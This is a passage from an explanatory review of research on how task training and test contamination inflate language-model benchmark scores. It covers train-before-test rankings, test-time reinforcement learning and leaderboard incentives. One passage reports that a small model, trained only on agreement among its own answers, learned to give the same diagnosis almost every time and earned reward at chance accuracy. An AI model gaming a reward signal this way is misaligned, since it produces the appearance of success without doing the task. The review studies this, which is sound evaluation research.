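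The format experiment shows what that something probably is. Take the question "Which planet is nearest to the Sun?" with the options Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth. Under cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four names as continuations. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the names with the letters A to D, and the model must pick a letter. Both formats use likelihood scoring and require the same knowledge, but the multiple-choice format also requires the model to connect the name with its letter.

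MMLU normally uses letters, while ARC's science questions and HellaSwag's unfinished passages normally use cloze scoring. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested all three benchmarks both ways. The table shows the gap, in points, between newer and older models.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
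| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

The only significant gap was in the middle column, where the newer models led. So they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but these results give no evidence that they knew more.

Memorised test items would be a poor explanation for this pattern. A model that had memorised the answer to the planet question should give "Mercury" a high probability under cloze scoring too. This argument isn't conclusive, because the leaked copy of GSM8K in Olmo 3's data didn't help with a differently formatted test, and a model that memorised lettered answers might likewise fail to use them in another format. The last column is stronger evidence against memorisation. The older models caught up after finetuning on data from other benchmarks, which couldn't have given them the memorised answers they supposedly lacked.

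Research on how models learn supports treating the format as a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested the same facts in several forms throughout one model's training. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 steps, answer open questions after 85,000, and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It could judge whether a statement was true only much later.

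None of this applies directly to GSM8K, where models write out a solution instead of picking a letter. Finetuning on 600,000 worked problems teaches a good deal of arithmetic and problem solving as well as the format. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K may well have reflected a real advantage in school mathematics, which older models could gain through the same finetuning.

### Instruction-tuned and chat models

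Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models outscored the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, slightly smaller leads than the newer base models had. After equal finetuning, these leads shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 points.

The team suggests that early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat had little task practice because their developers mostly wanted answers that people would prefer, and paid little attention to benchmarks. Meta's report on Llama 2 contains no benchmark results for the chat versions. Later developers trained with benchmarks in mind. If all tuned models had had plenty of task practice, there would be no gap.

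A recent base model may therefore have trained on more multiple-choice questions than an instruction-tuned model from early 2023. The study compares newer models with older ones rather than each tuned model with its own base, so it can't show how much instruction tuning improved any tuned model.

### Is task practice the cause?

The team also fitted a causal model of these results. They assumed that a model's date affects its accuracy through the amount of compute, through the amount of task training, and directly, with the direct effect covering any other improvement. Nobody can observe how much task training a model has had, but finetuning sets it to the same level for every model, so any gap that remains is the direct effect. They estimated the effect through task training at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the direct effect at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K.

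The GSM8K estimate of zero has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% margin is about 6 points either way. Newer models could have a real advantage of several points on GSM8K that the study could not detect. On MMLU the standard error is 0.9 points, which leaves little room for such an advantage.

The causal reading also depends on the benefit of practice saturating. Suppose a newer model has already done 100,000 exercises and an older one none, and both now do another 100,000. Their practice is effectively equal only if the newer model's extra 100,000 no longer make a difference. The team's evidence for saturation is that the older models did catch up, which is also the result they want to explain. This is less circular than it sounds, because without saturation the newer models should still have been ahead unless some weakness offset their extra practice. Incomplete saturation is a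 more serious problem where a gap remains, because the gap could then come from extra practice or from a better model.

Gaps did remain on two of five harder benchmarks. For all five, the team reused the models it had already finetuned, testing the mathematics versions on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and the multiple-choice versions on the other four.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models, as released | After equal finetuning | Still significant? |
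|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the finetuning data was a poor match. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the finetuning questions had four, so the models had rarely used the letters from E onwards. They tested this by removing six wrong options from each question. Finetuning then removed two thirds of the lead instead of one third, which supports their explanation, though a lead of 1.6 points remained. They also point out that MATH problems contain much more LaTeX than the finetuning data, but they didn't test whether this explains the lead on MATH. Newer models may instead be better at hard mathematics, and the finetuning data, which was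 mostly at school level, wouldn't have closed such a gap.

The results on GPQA and MuSR help to distinguish the effect of training on similar questions from that of leaked test questions. The leaderboard's maintainers had chosen both benchmarks because contamination was unlikely. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, and the lead disappeared after training on other questions. But the leads were small and most models scored not far above chance, so these results are weaker evidence than those on MMLU.

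The team tested its method by moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. The gaps between newer and older models were then 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K before finetuning, and no more than 1.4 points after it. The team also checked whether its finetuning settings suited older models better. It tried five learning rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. The estimated gap moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

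Another check split the models by language instead of date. Those trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 higher on GSM8K than the mainly English ones, but these gaps also vanished after finetuning. Differences in how much models have trained on a task can evidently make almost any grouping of them look important.

The study also assumes that finetuning a finished model has about the same effect as including task data in pretraining. To test this, the team trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and score. It was 65% accurate with MMLU scores and 74% accurate with GSM8K scores. After the team finetuned the older models on 64,000 examples, accuracy fell to about 52%, barely better than chance. With 56 models and a classifier that was only moderately accurate before finetuning, this evidence is suggestive at best.

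### A base model with and without instruction data

The video company Bilibili ran a direct test by training the same base model twice, with instruction data in only one run. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a base model with 1.9 billion non-embedding parameters, trained on 2.8 trillion tokens of mainly Chinese and English text. The mix included some instruction data during the last 400 billion tokens, while the learning rate fell. Bilibili trained a second model, Index-1.9B-Pure, with the same recipe but filtered out all instruction-like data.

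| Benchmark | Pure | With instruction data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.2 | 52.5 | 6.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 46.5 | 57.0 | 10.5 |
| CMMLU (Chinese counterpart of MMLU) | 45.2 | 52.8 | 7.6 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 80.7 | 18.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 42.0 | 65.2 | 23.2 |
| ARC Easy | 61.1 | 81.4 | 20.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 28.2 | 15.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.2 | 18.9 | 6.7 |

The gains on MMLU and GSM8K are close to the leads that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for newer models. This is good support for their interpretation, because the instruction data was added during pretraining and the training recipe was otherwise the same, though the comparison covers only one pair of small models.

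Adding instruction data raised the average score of Bilibili's model on the first six benchmarks from 50.6 to 64.9. Llama 2 13B, which is nearly seven times its size, scored 57.5 on the same six, so Bilibili's model beats it only with the instruction data. Both versions of Bilibili's model count as base models.

The very large gains on HellaSwag and ARC may be partly due to the scoring. On these benchmarks, Li and colleagues scored each model both by the text of the options and by their letters, and reported the higher result. A model that can't use letters gets its text score, while a model trained on multiple choice gets whichever score is higher. The format experiment suggests that scoring by letter greatly raises such a model's results on these same benchmarks.

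### Finding an unpractised baseline

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as their main base model because they couldn't rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, had trained on the output of other language models. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air. This choice works well for a study of writing style but is less useful for measuring what instruction tuning adds, since the baseline should then be the model that the tuning started from.

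A version saved before mid-training is closer to a model that hasn't trained on task data, and Bilibili has released one for Index-1.9B. But mid-training also adds mathematics, code and better web text, so a comparison that starts from this version can't separate the effect of instruction data from the effects of the other additions. Bilibili's Pure model avoids that problem, but producing such a model means running the final stage of training a second time, which few developers are likely to do for a large model.

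Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or discourage task training. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers chose not to ban it, so that everyone could do it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same task data before testing it. Researchers have since used this approach to rank models and to compare tuned models with their base versions.

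## Comparing models after giving each the same task training

After the comparison of 56 base models, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) tested whether giving models the same task training makes different benchmarks rank them similarly. They used 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They call this method train-before-test, as opposed to direct evaluation, the usual practice of testing models as released.

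### The procedure

For each benchmark, the researchers set aside test questions and train a separate copy of every model on the same training examples. They choose the training settings using other held-out data, the validation set, before testing the copies.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters from six families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi. They finetuned a separate copy of each model on each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 finetuned models. The benchmarks were mostly multiple choice and included RTE, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag. They trained each copy for five passes on at most 50,000 examples, tried three learning rates and kept the version with the best validation score. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged.

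They tried every instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template and kept whichever worked better on the validation set. In direct evaluation, however, they tried only one zero-shot prompt per benchmark for base models, and testing a base model with a single prompt can badly understate what it can do.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It goes through every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

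τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of models and disagree only on A and B, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Under direct evaluation, τ averaged 0.52 over the 276 possible pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks typically disagreed on which model was better in 24% of model pairs. After the models received the same task training, the average rose to 0.76 and disagreement fell to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Before this training, even benchmarks for the same skill often disagreed. The average τ for the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

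Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the average under direct evaluation from 0.52 to 0.61, over a third of the way to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues consider such examples a weaker form of task preparation.

A good part of the agreement comes from differences in size, since a 14-billion-parameter model will beat one with half a billion on almost any benchmark once both have practised. When the team compared only models of similar size, agreement was much lower:

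| Parameters (billions) | τ, direct evaluation | τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helped in every group. But among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks would still disagree about more than a third of the pairs. The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the team left out five on which more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve with training.

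Rankings could also agree because finetuning itself produces the order. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked models by perplexity on encyclopedia articles, forum questions and paper abstracts from 2025, all newer than the models. For base models, the perplexity ranking before any finetuning agreed well with the task rankings after it (τ = 0.78), so most of the order already existed at the end of pretraining. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. The team had expected this because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

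### Base models and their own tuned versions

Zhang and colleagues' rankings include 24 pairs of a base model and its tuned version, though the team doesn't compare the two models in each pair. The table shows where some of these pairs placed among the 61 models on Natural Questions Open (NQ-Open), a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. A gap of one or two places means little, because the team let models swap places when the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

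| Model | Direct: base / tuned | After equal training: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 / 24 | 3 / 4 |
| Yi 6B | 8 / 41 | 19 / 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 / 14 | 20 / 12 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40 / 39 | 10 / 11 |
| Gemma 7B | 4 / 20 | 8 / 24 |

Across all 24 pairs, the average gap between a base model and its tuned version fell from about 12 places to about 5. Most of the tuned models had ranked far below their base versions on this benchmark, probably because they tend to answer in full sentences when the scoring requires a name or a date. Training on a few thousand examples would correct that.

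NQ-Open is an extreme case, so the overall ranking is a better guide. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. After equal training, one such combination accounted for 86% of the variation, compared with 70% under direct evaluation. When the models are ranked by that combination, the two versions are adjacent in 13 of the 24 pairs, and the base model is ahead in 17. If the order within each pair were decided by a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that instruction tuning slightly lowers what a model can reach. The largest gap is for Gemma 7B, whose base version finished 16 places ahead.

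Instruction tuning may still have taught the models something that this result doesn't show. Thousands of entailment examples may teach a base model the same things that its tuned version had already learned from other tasks. The tuned model's head start would then disappear, although it would have mattered to anyone without those examples. A ranking also doesn't show how many points separate the models.

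### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set. AIME, an American mathematics contest, has only 30 questions a year. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) proposes a two-stage method that needs only one question with a known answer. Both stages use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

In the first stage, the model attempts the one labelled question 32 times per round and receives a reward for each correct answer. This mainly teaches it what the task requires, such as putting the final answer in a box.

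The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. If 14 of the answers are "12" and no other answer is as common, those 14 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, whether or not 12 is right. This training helps if the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

The second stage can fail badly without the first. Wang and Heckel tried it alone on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of hospital cases with four possible diagnoses. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. This earned the reward because its responses agreed with each other, but its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing.

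With both stages and one labelled case per diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3% on this benchmark. MedGemma-3-4B-it, which is already instruction-tuned, rose from 69.4% to 86%, so general instruction tuning had not made that model familiar with the task. On GSM8K and MathQA, the method raised the correlation between the two rankings of models from 0.58 to 0.91, much as supervised training had done for Zhang and colleagues. For one small model on GSM8K, the method also took less time than supervised training (6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, compared with 32 times).

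### The Qwen2.5-Math comparison

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained for mathematics, and to models that various teams had finetuned from it. In direct evaluation, the finetuned models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models went through both stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the finetuned ones. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and across MATH500 (a 500-question selection from MATH), AIME and OlympiadBench. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the gains reported for such training come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

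DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent lead. It had been trained on reasoning written by a much stronger model, which Wang and Heckel suggest can add ability that remains an advantage after both models receive the same task training. Its lead may be understated, because they limited answers to 3,072 tokens and models of this kind often write longer reasoning.

The 27-point figure needs some caution because Wang and Heckel took the direct scores from earlier publications instead of rerunning the tests, so the prompts and sampling may differ between the "before" and "after" scores. The base model's direct score comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which showed how much a chat template can lower such a model's score. A better prompt alone might have removed some of the 27 points.

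A comparison of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning has the same weakness but shows the effect clearly.

| Benchmark | Direct: base / finetuned | After both stages: base / finetuned |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.6 / 50.0 | 40.5 / 46.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1 / 14.7 | 9.6 / 12.5 |

If a model's score rises from 0.6% to 40% after training on one labelled question, the low first score was not due to a lack of mathematical ability. The finetuned model still led by almost 6 points on MATH500, however, so familiarity with the task does not explain all of its gain.

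Almost all the finetuned models in these comparisons came from projects that trained a base model to reason about mathematics, so the result may not hold for instruction tuning in general. OPT-IML's tuning tasks, for example, were mostly unrelated to any one benchmark, and nobody has compared OPT and OPT-IML with this procedure.

### How far the method can be trusted

Supervised train-before-test results depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, which uses a single labelled question, changing that question moved the score by less than 1 point. The variation between datasets is a serious problem for measuring how good one model is. Whether it also distorts comparisons between models is less clear, because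 the experiment used only one. If a poor dataset lowers every model's score equally, the gaps between them stay the same.

The reinforcement learning method avoids this but trains models on the test questions. It never uses the answers, but a model could still get better at those particular questions without getting better at the task. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 randomly in half, ran the second stage on 250 questions and tested the models on both halves. For every model, accuracy was only slightly lower on the untouched half than on the half used for training. This largely rules out overfitting to particular questions.

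The split can't detect a leak in pretraining, though, because both halves would have leaked together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present strong evidence of such a leak in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the question word for word.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
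|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Given only part of each question, the Qwen model also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 2% of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. The two AIME rows are a useful control because their questions come from the same contest in different years, although 20% of 30 questions is only six.

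Wu and colleagues connect the leak to an earlier finding that Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are random. They reproduced the effect, then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They argue that reinforcement learning on MATH-500 can bring out answers the model had already memorised. They attribute another part of the apparent gain to the model getting used to the chat template.

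This matters for the Qwen2.5-Math result because majority voting could have the same effect. If a model has memorised an answer, that answer will probably be the most common of its 32 attempts, and the second stage will reinforce it. The base model and its finetuned versions share the same pretraining, so the leak favours none of them. But it could make them look alike, since better reasoning helps little on questions whose answers they can all recall. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lead shows that the test can still detect some differences. The most convincing check would be to repeat the comparison on questions written after the models' release. The 30 AIME questions from 2025, which Wang and Heckel pooled with those from 2024, are too few for that.

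Majority voting doesn't suit programming tasks, because two correct programs rarely look the same. Supervised training needs a training set, which Zhang and colleagues urge benchmark designers to supply. Neither method works on a commercial model that outsiders can't finetune.

### Released performance and potential

Direct evaluation and train-before-test can rank the same two models differently without either being wrong. Direct evaluation measures how well a model performs as the user receives it, while train-before-test measures how well it could perform for someone with task data and the means to finetune it. Zhang and colleagues call the second measure the model's potential and recommend reporting both.

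LM-Harmony, a leaderboard of model potential, argues for giving models the same task training before comparing them. Its analogy is a choice between a weaker student who crammed for the test and a stronger one who came underprepared. Most people would prefer the stronger student, but the analogy assumes that the student will get time to prepare. Most people who use a language model never finetune it, so a model that needs thousands of examples before it answers in the right form is worse for them. A high score that comes from earlier training on the task is much less useful to a company about to adapt a model to its own documents.

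The difference is especially important for instruction tuning, which is meant to let a model do a task without being trained on it. Train-before-test can't measure that ability, because once every model has trained on a task such as RTE, the task is a supervised test for all of them, whatever was in their tuning data. The method can show that a tuned model's lead disappears after every model trains on the task, but not what caused the lead.

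Potential also depends on the target. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that base models' scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with their tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades open-ended medical advice. Such scores correlated much more strongly, above 0.9, with how often the base model preferred a response that met a set of criteria to one that broke some of them. This is a reason to be careful with the idea that one factor explains potential, because Zhang and colleagues included only two benchmarks on which the model writes its own answer. The evidence is indirect, however, because Li and colleagues compared base models' scores with those of models whose developers had tuned them in different ways.

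Which model scores higher can also depend on how much training both receive. *No Second Run* (2026) measures how many points a model gains for every tenfold increase in training data, and reports that a model with a lower initial score can overtake one that started higher. Suppose model A scores 60 after 100 examples and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 56 and gains 8. A still leads 65 to 64 after 1,000 examples, but B leads 72 to 70 after 10,000. Claims about a model's potential are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how much training they gave.

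### What leaderboards reward

Equal training might also change how developers behave. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse a leaderboard as a game. The organiser moves first and chooses an amount of task training, Δ, to give every model. Each developer i then decides how much extra training e_i to do for that benchmark. A model of underlying quality θ_i gets the score v(θ_i, Δ + e_i), and its developer's payoff is

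U_i = R_rank(i) − c(e_i)

where R is the reward for the model's rank and c is the cost of the extra training. Setting Δ to zero gives an ordinary leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only their own. They prove that if one exists, the models are ranked by quality and no developer does any extra training. The developer of the weakest model will finish last anyway, so they gain nothing from extra training. The next developer up then stays ahead without it, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the one with the best model.

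However, there is no equilibrium if any developer can overtake the model directly above for less than the higher rank is worth. That developer will train for the benchmark, the overtaken developer will want to respond, and the choices will never settle. The paper's abstract states that current benchmarks create games with no equilibrium, but the proof shows this only under that condition. The condition seems likely to hold on a crowded leaderboard, though the team didn't measure what a rank is worth to a real developer.

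Giving every model the same task training makes it harder for one to overtake another with extra training, because training has diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande and fitted a curve to each model's progress. With no training from the organiser, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 steps for every model, it would take at least 384,668 more. The second figure is an extrapolation to over a hundred times the length of the training they observed. The five models also range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so they differed unusually widely in quality. Rival models of the same size would be closer in quality, and their ranking would be easier to change.

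The proof assumes that a better model scores higher after any given amount of task training, that developers know how good their rivals' models are, and that scores contain no noise. Chen and colleagues list noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors as topics for future work, and concede that equal training may make it harder to distinguish a model's general ability from its capacity to adapt during evaluation. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) raises the separate problem that a common benchmark can lead developers to invest in the same capabilities. This could happen even if the leaderboard ranked every model correctly by quality.
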